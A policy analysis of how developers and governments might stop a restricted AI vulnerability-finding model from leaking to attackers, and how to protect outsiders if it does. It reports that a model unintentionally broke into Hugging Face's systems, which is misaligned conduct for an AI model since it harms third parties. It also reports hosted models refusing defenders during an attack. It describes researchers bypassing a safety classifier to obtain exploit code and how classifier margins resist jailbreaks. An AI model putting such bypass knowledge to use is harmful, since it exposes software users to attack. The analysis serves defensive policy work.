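Hosted access lets members use the model without having the weights, and it lets the provider close a stolen account. Closing an account is easier when each member has their own. If 25 people share one login, a thief's requests are mixed in with theirs, and closing the account cuts off all of them.

How much this limits the damage depends on how quickly somebody notices. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview reportedly had access for two weeks. The model took about 60 hours to find its attack on the HAWK signature method, so two weeks would have been enough for five consecutive searches of that length. If the developer had closed the account within a day, the users would have had time for less than half a search.

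Monitoring can also fail unnoticed. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that keeping customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers", some of whom presumably don't want another company storing their code. The stored data is also a new target for theft, because a log of members' requests and the model's answers would contain many of the flaws the model had found. Anyone who stole the log could learn about those flaws without using the model.

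### Limits on what each member can do

A hospital's security team may need help checking a reported flaw but never need to build an exploit. If its account can't produce exploits, a thief who steals the login can't use it to produce them. Anthropic's three tiers follow this principle, and its caps on users in the upper two leave fewer logins to steal.

The classifiers on Fable, the public version of Mythos, are a stricter form of the same measure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter will usually reach something in the margin that is of little use to an attacker. A universal jailbreak would defeat this, because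 it would get the harmful requests through as well.

A wider margin makes a leak less likely but blocks more legitimate work. It hinders programmers during ordinary debugging and responders during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face's staff in July. A developer can rely more on identity checks and less on refusals for members, but this gives less protection if someone steals a member's login.

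### Protecting the weights

A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for protecting a model's weights. Each level is defined by the attacks a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
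| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The order of RAND's levels is still useful, but the attackers' budgets date from when people did most of the hacking. In 2026, researchers spent about $1,000 building attacks on Firefox, which is RAND's limit for an amateur. The researchers were not amateurs and had published fixes to work from, but $1,000 now buys far more hacking than it did in 2024. A company that met level 3 in 2024 may need stronger defences to stop the same gang today.

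Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says the standard's security measures protect model weights against non-state attackers. They include limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The policy behind the standard covered criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees, as well as state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically with new methods of attack, or the most sophisticated insiders.

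In 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, notes that ASL-3 protections still apply to Anthropic's models and that the company's security must now cover insider threats. The policy also recommends RAND's level 4 for the industry, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached it. Anthropic has acknowledged that some of the strongest countermeasures it once planned, such as making its models highly resistant to misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

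Google DeepMind's framework of 2025 was less demanding. It recommended only level 2 for a model that could greatly help with serious cyberattacks.

These standards cover gangs in the most detail and foreign intelligence services in the least. The published commitments are therefore weakest against intelligence services, which are more likely than gangs to have the dozens of advanced chips needed to run a stolen Mythos.

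Limiting outgoing data slows theft because the file containing a model's weights is so large. Mythos is estimated at 8 terabytes, which a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy in about 18 hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 1% of that speed, copying would take 74 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. The limit wouldn't stop a thief from carrying out a storage device, so the developer also needs physical security and a rule that no one can access the weights alone.

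Most of the burden falls on the developer, which has to buy equipment and accept slower research. The measures are worthwhile for outsiders, because stronger protection for weights doesn't hinder the people who use the model for defence.

### Distillation and fraudulent accounts

Developers try to prevent distillation by verifying who opens an account, looking for patterns across accounts and sending suspicious requests to a weaker model. They can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is often more useful for training than the final answer.

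Early detection reduces what a copier gets. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators collected about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. If Anthropic had stopped it after ten days, the copiers would have had 6.4 million exchanges instead of 28.8 million. They could still have trained on those and might have quickly opened new accounts.

The same checks make it harder for resellers to supply banned customers, but they also affect honest customers. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 10 million ordinary accounts would inconvenience 10,000 people. Identity checks also exclude people without accepted documents.

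Blocking distillation mainly slows replication. A rival that can't copy the model's answers can still train a model on its own data, but may need longer. These checks also don't help once a finding or a set of weights has leaked, because the thief no longer needs an account.

### Chip controls

US export rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

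It is too early to measure the rule's effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Moonshot made the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5, so such a delay would matter to outsiders.

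The hazard rates used earlier give a rough idea of how much. Suppose the rule halved the rate of replication from 1.5 to 0.75 a year. Without leaks, attackers would then wait 16 months on average for an equivalent capability, up from eight. With leaks at 0.25 a year, they would wait 12 months, up from just under seven. The risk of leaks therefore shortens outsiders' protection by about four months at the slower rate, compared with one month at the faster one. Chip controls make it more important to prevent leaks, which has to be done by other means.

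Export controls also do little about a stolen model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but Mythos might run on about 28, and a state could use chips it already owns. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

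Chip makers and overseas data centres lose sales under the rule, and Chinese laboratories lose computing power. The rule may also hurt some defenders, because companies that turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July, would have older tools if Chinese releases slowed.

### The export-control directive of 12 June

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to the models themselves. Officials already had reason to take Mythos seriously. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". The Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* later reported an unnamed official's narrower statement that one of Anthropic's models had found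 flaws in such systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The company and US agencies had been working together on the testing, so the episode is evidence of what the model could do, not of a leak.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no details of the concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

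The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's filter and had the model identify several software flaws. For one of them, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that conversations with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the order.

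Customers had to act as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every product that gave their staff access to the two models, check whether foreign employees or contractors had access, and record when they cut it off. A company could have been using Fable through a coding tool without knowing.

More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open ones, for security work. They thought it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason while America's adversaries were advancing quickly.

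The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, and some American organisations regained access. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models (ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, but was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign members.

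### Did the directive reduce exposure or disarm defenders?

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. On 12 June it could not be sure how much the bypass would unlock, and Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. Some officials reportedly also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Withdrawing the models would have ended any such access, even if nobody knew which account to close. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, between a twentieth and a tenth of the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected rivals to need to catch up.

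The order also led to some lasting improvements. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

However, there is little evidence that attackers lost anything. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Several could also identify the same flaws, so an attacker could have used one of those models to do what the report described.

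Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the comparison covers only the flaws in the report. A method that exposes easy flaws might also expose hard ones, though the company said this one had revealed no ability specific to Mythos. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Defenders did lose something, because members had been using these models to write patches and check new software before release as well as to find flaws. Barring foreign nationals was also a poor way to separate defenders from attackers, since it excluded a French engineer at an American hospital but not an American criminal.

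The experts' letter supports this side of the argument less clearly than it seems to. If the models were not uniquely good, defenders and attackers alike could switch to others and would lose little. Each side lost the advantage of Mythos over the next-best model, and the people entitled to use that advantage were nearly all defenders. Attackers had at most a narrow way around Fable's filter.

So the directive probably hindered defenders more than it reduced outsiders' exposure, though it hindered them only slightly and briefly. Members already knew of more flaws than maintainers could fix, so repairs could continue through a fortnight without new discoveries. Anthropic could also have improved its classifier without withdrawing Mythos from the members. The case for the directive would be much stronger if the suspected Chinese access was real, but the only public evidence is a single anonymous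 account.

Part of the problem was that the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. A government might still weigh these factors differently, especially if it had intelligence it couldn't share.

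### Government access before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that promised a more orderly process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

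- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The idea built on testing agreements the government had made in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

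Giving government testers early access can help prevent leaks if they find a weak filter before the public gets the model. A second opinion on applicants for membership might reveal ties the developer doesn't know about. But members would lose up to 30 days of their head start, or about a sixth of it if rivals are six months behind.

The capability could then leak from the government too. The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, which is sensible given that the NSA lost EternalBlue.

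Outsiders can't check how any of this works. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and the government has refused to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and asked for records that identify the trusted partners as well. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what remains unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

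Classifying the test is defensible because a rival might use a published threshold as a target. The reason for keeping the membership rules secret is less clear. Nolan (2026) reported critics' worry that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Small laboratories will also struggle to prepare for rules they can't read.

Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, two weeks after the directive, it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. By its own terms, the order authorises no mandatory licensing, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose two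 products has good reason to agree to a government request.

The think tank, which often criticises Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its stronger point is that an administration able to choose the early users in secret could favour its friends, and neither Congress nor a rejected applicant would necessarily know. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

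### Which obligations bind?

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. Companies should also make sure their models don't unintentionally break into other systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

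The accord could help if auditors examine who has access to restricted models and how the company protects its weights. But none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, sets a security level for weights or a standard for admitting members. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
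| Terms of access to a restricted model | Members | The developer can end their access |
| Chip export rules | Chip sellers and data centres | Legal penalties |
| Directive of 12 June | Anthropic, until 30 June | Legal penalties while it was in force |
| Executive order of 2 June | Federal agencies | Outsiders can't enforce it in court |
| Framework for early government access | No company, formally | Possibly pressure from the government |
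| September accord | No one, legally | Damage to the company's reputation |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights. Each company decides what to promise in its framework, so a developer that commits only to stopping criminal gangs would not break its promise if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights.

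## Ways to make a leak less harmful to outsiders

The hospital still has some protection if every measure for keeping a capability inside the group fails. The harm a criminal gang can do with a leaked capability depends on which flaws remain in the hospital's software, how soon the hospital learns of the danger, and what help it can get during an attack. Developers, members and governments can improve all three before a leak. Most of this work also helps if the gang downloads an equivalent model instead.

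### Differential access

Differential access means controlling who can use an AI model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Developers often decide whether to restrict an ability by asking how people could misuse it. Under differential access, they also ask which defenders could use it safely. If developers never give any defenders access, defenders fall further behind anyone who steals or copies the model.

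Researchers set out three versions of the idea in June 2025, ten months before Glasswing:

| Approach | Suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Everyone, with extra help or incentives for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Vetted defenders, with limits on what each can do |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities | A few defenders, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments |

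Suppose a developer has a model that finds complicated software flaws. The developer first sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source code. It then gives a flaw-finding tool to people who can serve that goal, in this case security researchers and open-source programmers, before anyone else gets one. A bank with excellent security would not get early access unless its staff worked on that code.

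Glasswing began close to "deny by default", and Anthropic's current tiers are a form of managed access. Anthropic also gives some customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to scan their own code with Mythos 5. Anthropic says they receive a description of each flaw and a suggested fix, but can't ask Mythos for an exploit. A thief with such a customer's login could do much less than one with a member's login. The thief might still find flaws in an open-source program by submitting a copy of it, unless Anthropic checks who owns the code.

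In a stricter arrangement, a few operators keep the model and use it to attack other organisations' systems, with those organisations' permission. A hospital, for example, would get a list of its weak points without having to run anything itself. But each operator would hold such lists for all its clients, which would make it a target for thieves.

### Choosing members by size or by reach

Large organisations are easier to vet and better at looking after an account. For outsiders, though, it matters more how many people depend on a member's software and whether the member can fix it. Suppose a developer has one place left and three candidates. All the numbers here are invented:

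| Candidate | Outsiders using its software | Chance it fixes a given flaw in time | Share of users who install the fix in time | Outsiders protected from the flaw, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 0 | 80% | Not applicable | 0 |
| Maker of patient-record software | 5,000 | 80% | 90% | 3,600 |
| Volunteer open-source project | 1,000,000 | 10% | 60% | 60,000 |

The volunteer project is the best choice, even though it fixes only one flaw in ten in time. Paying for an engineer who raised that rate to 40% would protect another 180,000 outsiders, far more than giving a place to either of the other candidates. The bank might still deserve a place because its customers would suffer if it failed, but its size alone does little to help the hospital.

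Anthropic already gives weight to reach. It says its next Glasswing expansions will favour operators of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Measuring reach by counting users, however, would give a low score to a control program that runs in only 40 water plants, although an attack on it could leave several towns without safe water.

### Checking flaws and fixing them

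In Anthropic's usual process, an outside security firm reproduces each suspected flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. This saves maintainers from false alarms, but it is slow. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000 suspected flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November there were almost 9,000 more suspected flaws but only a few hundred more reviews. At 400 reviews a month, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than six years.

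The company's answer is OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings, without human review, to open-source projects that sign up. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), a project gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email, then further scans at intervals. The reports explain each suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and sometimes how to fix it. Maintainers can specify which parts of the program to test and how to rate severity.

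Professional testers examined 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. This is much better than Daniel Stenberg's experience with cURL. But the testers checked whether the findings were real, and maintainers may be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software is widely used, said a report with a working exploit was "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately.

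Such a report would also be very useful to a thief. OSS Scanner shortens the time before maintainers learn of a flaw, but it puts more descriptions of unfixed flaws in more inboxes. Findings that nobody has validated have no 90-day deadline for publication, so a project could leave one unfixed for a year without its users knowing.

Faster reporting solves only part of the problem. Of the findings that Anthropic had reported by 2 November, 63% had gone straight to maintainers without the outside check. Maintainers had responded to 71% of all the reports but had fixed only 12% of the flaws. The longer delay therefore came after they responded.

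Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as being for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. That makes sense, because more reports wouldn't help a volunteer who is already overwhelmed, but it also means that users of the most neglected projects benefit least.

### Money for repairs

The overwhelmed projects mostly need people's time. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits to its original support for Glasswing, through a Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help open-source projects. The credits can pay for Claude to draft a patch, but not for a maintainer's working hours.

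A rough calculation suggests those hours are affordable. If each of the 4,458 reported flaws with no known fix took an engineer two days, the total would be about 40 years of work, or $8 million at $200,000 a year. The two days are a guess, and newcomers would need longer to understand unfamiliar code. But even four times that cost would be less than the value of the new credits.

Some of the fund is for designs that rule out a whole class of attack. Such designs could protect outsiders from flaws nobody has found yet, including those a stolen model would find. About two thirds of the publicly catalogued flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but rewriting old software is slow and can introduce new mistakes.

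### Gold Eagle

When several AI companies scan the same program, its maintainers may receive several reports of the same flaw. The White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to combine findings from government and industry, decide which are most urgent and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) listed among the participants CISA, the Treasury and Defense departments, and open-source organisations and infrastructure operators that the government did not name.

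In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that identifies duplicate vulnerability reports and helps with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). If five companies each reported the same 100 flaws to a project, removing duplicates would leave it 100 reports to read instead of 500, but it would still have to fix all 100 flaws.

Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to repair anything. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts asked from the start whether it could get flaws fixed. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That could be valuable to a hospital with one technician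 and 200 pending updates.

A single theft from a clearinghouse could also expose many companies' unfixed flaws. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day. Gold Eagle could lower the risk by storing only enough detail to recognise duplicates and leaving the full technical details with whoever found each flaw.

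### Equipment that operators can't easily patch

Power plants and water utilities rely on controllers and industrial networks that may run for decades. Their operators often can't shut the equipment down to patch it, so known flaws can go unfixed for years. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* mentioned a recent attack on American water systems that used an exploit script apparently written by AI.

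Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced the same day as OSS Scanner, offers the company's strongest models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that protect such equipment. The eleven founding partners include CrowdStrike, Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Working through them makes sense because one equipment maker or security company may serve hundreds of utilities that could not use Mythos safely themselves.

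The programme is starting with a small group to learn what works. In *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, Constantin (2026) cited Axios' reporting that Anthropic had not said who would pay for the computing, and that it was unclear how partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities. When a flaw can't be fixed, an operator can still block outside connections to the vulnerable controller or move it to a separate network. These steps also help against a leaked exploit, even if the operator doesn't know which flaw it uses.

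Neither launch is yet evidence that outsiders are safer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had found many flaws but had not reduced the risk enough. To show that the new programmes do better, their operators would need to publish how long each flaw stays unpatched and how many machines have the fix.

### Ending the head start when repairs are in place

A developer that plans to release a restricted capability can set a release date or wait until users have installed certain repairs. A date is easy to plan for and puts pressure on slow maintainers. But in Commey's model, a head start has to be long enough for defenders to get their protection in place in time, and a fixed date does not guarantee that.

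Suppose suppliers publish fixes for the 50 most dangerous flaws on day 60, and 2% of all affected machines install them each day. If the head start ends on day 90, 40% of those machines are still exposed. If it instead lasts until 90% have the fixes, it ends on day 105, and the extra 15 days protect three quarters of the machines still exposed on day 90.

The rule is less attractive if users install fixes more slowly. At 0.5% a day, it would take until day 240 for 90% of machines to have the fixes. The open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 came out about five months after it, around day 150. After that, continued restriction would do little to stop attackers who could download that model, while defenders would still be waiting. A sensible rule would therefore end the head start when the repairs are in place or when attackers can easily get an equivalent, whichever comes first. A confirmed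 theft by one foreign government would not be enough to end it, because release would still give the capability to thousands of criminals who lacked it.

An independent party would have to measure the repairs, because a developer that wants to sell its model has a reason to declare them finished early, and members with exclusive access to the tool have a reason to go slowly. Anthropic's dashboard counts the fixes that maintainers have released but not how many users have installed them, so it could not yet support such a rule.

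Biology has no close equivalent of an installed patch. A head start there might end once companies that make DNA to order can recognise a newly dangerous sequence and refuse to produce it.

### Help during an attack

The industry's August open letter called on leading AI developers to give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents. According to Axios, the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Anthropic has since said it offers models and technical support, including help responding to attacks, to more than half of US states and to large infrastructure operators (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

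A hospital that waits until the night of an attack to apply for access will get it too late, even if the developer decides within two days. The hospital could instead prove its identity in advance and receive an inactive account. During an attack, the developer would call a number already on file, switch the account on and let access expire after three days. If 5,000 hospitals each used such an account for three days a year, the accounts would be active for a total of about 41 years, compared with 5,000 years if they were always on.

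An attacker already inside the hospital's network could read its email and take over the account, or stage an incident to get one activated. The developer can limit the damage by letting the account analyse malicious code but not build new exploits. Responders should also log in from a machine that has never connected to the affected network.

Another option is a model that responders run on their own computers, as Hugging Face did in July when hosted models refused to help. Such a model works without an internet connection, and evidence from the attack stays on site. If the weights are already public, nothing restricted can leak. But the model may be weaker than the attacker's, and few hospitals have the hardware to run it. It may also contain hidden faults. A government institute could test a suitable model beforehand, which would reduce this risk without eliminating it, and publish a hash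 so responders could check that they had the same copy.

Giving responders the weights of Mythos itself would be a mistake for most purposes. One careless recipient could cause a permanent leak, as happened when Meta shared LLaMA with researchers.

### Telling outsiders about a leak

Outsiders can act on a warning even when no fix exists. In September 2026, Citrix patched flaws in NetScaler that attackers were already exploiting. Many organisations use NetScaler for remote access to their networks. *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the official warning came too late for some customers. With earlier notice, a hospital could have disconnected its NetScaler device for the weekend or limited who could reach it, and saved its logs for investigators.

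After a leak from a restricted group, what a developer can usefully tell people depends on what escaped:

- **Stolen findings:** The developer knows exactly which flaws the thief has. It should tell the maintainers the same day, then give users the product's name and a way to reduce the danger.
- **A stolen login:** The developer can look up which programs the intruder examined and warn the people who maintain them.
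- **Stolen weights:** The developer can't predict which programs the thief will attack. It can still say which model escaped and when, so that hospitals bring forward delayed updates, test their backups and close unnecessary remote access.

Private notice can be very valuable. After the NSA warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, Microsoft published a fix a month before the tool appeared online.

A public warning that names a product shows other attackers where to look, and a capable model may then find the flaw within hours. That risk is a good reason to tell maintainers first, but not to keep users uninformed once attacks have begun. General warnings also lose their effect if they come too often, because a hospital, for example, can't postpone operations every month to install emergency updates.

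### Which leaks must a developer report?

Voluntary notice matters because the law requires little. A provision of California's SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it under that provision.

The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition could exclude enormous damage caused by a gang that closely directed a leaked model. It would also exclude the reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, which harmed nobody.

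New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but its definition of an incident largely follows California's.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. It is unclear whether a few people using a hosted model without permission would count as a serious breach.

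A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September (The Next Web, 2026). Manufacturers must report a flaw in their products once they know that attackers are exploiting it. They don't have to report a flaw under this rule just because someone has stolen a description of it, if nobody has used the description yet. But the theft might have to be reported as a severe security incident if the description was stolen from the manufacturer's own systems.

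| Rules | Leaks they clearly cover | Who receives the report, and when | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of weights that leads to injury or death; leaks that cause a catastrophe as defined | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only through anonymised annual summaries |
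| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely the same | An office in New York's financial regulator, within 72 hours | Mainly through annual reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including theft of weights for companies that signed the code | The EU's AI Office, within five days for theft of weights under the code | No general duty to tell it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Leaked flaws that attackers are exploiting | A national response team and ENISA, with a first warning within 24 hours | The manufacturer must inform affected users |

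Only the Cyber Resilience Act would reliably get a warning to the hospital, and only after attacks had started. A better rule would require developers to report any confirmed theft of weights or unfixed findings within a day or two, even if no one had been hurt, and to warn the maintainers at the same time.

### Making the group pay for outsiders' losses

Fines under the two state laws go to the state, so they don't compensate a hospital that has had to cancel operations. The hospital could sue the developer or the member that leaked the capability, but it would usually have to prove that the leak led to the attack and that somebody had been careless. The link to the leak is difficult to prove with stolen findings, because an exploit doesn't show which model found the flaw. Contracts can restrict claims further. Constantin reported that Anthropic caps its liability for OSS Scanner at $1,000.

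A shared fund would avoid some of these problems. American nuclear operators have one under the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator buys its own insurance, and if an accident at any reactor costs more than its operator's policy covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed limit. An AI developer could require similar contributions as a condition of membership.

If a leak costs outsiders $100 million on average and each member has a 0.5% chance of causing one each year, a fair contribution would be $500,000 a year per member. A member that cut its risk to 0.1% would pay $100,000, which would give it a reason to improve its security. A large bank could afford either amount but a volunteer project could not, so the developer would have to exempt members whose repairs protect many outsiders.

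Nobody has measured members' leak rates, so insurers would at first have to guess what to charge. They would also want to limit their losses from attacks by foreign governments. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck spent years in dispute with insurers that refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck before the parties settled. A fund that excluded state-backed attacks would not cover attacks by the governments most able to use stolen weights.

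A fund that pays out only after a proven leak could also tempt members to hide leaks. It would work better if members that promptly reported a leak paid less, and those that hid one paid for the whole loss themselves.

### Measures for each kind of leak

| What leaks | Most useful beforehand | Most useful afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Repairs to widely used software; products that give results without direct access | Warnings to maintainers of programs the intruder examined |
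| Weights | Installed repairs, safer software designs and separate networks for old equipment | A general alert, and emergency access for responders |
| Part of the ability | The same repairs, starting with flaws that weaker models can find | Tests of any model trained on the copied answers |
| Findings | Paid help for maintainers; fewer stored details of unfixed flaws | Same-day notice to maintainers, then workarounds and fixes for users |
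| Knowledge that it is possible | Repairs that start before any announcement | Faster repairs, or an earlier move to post-quantum encryption where that is the weakness |
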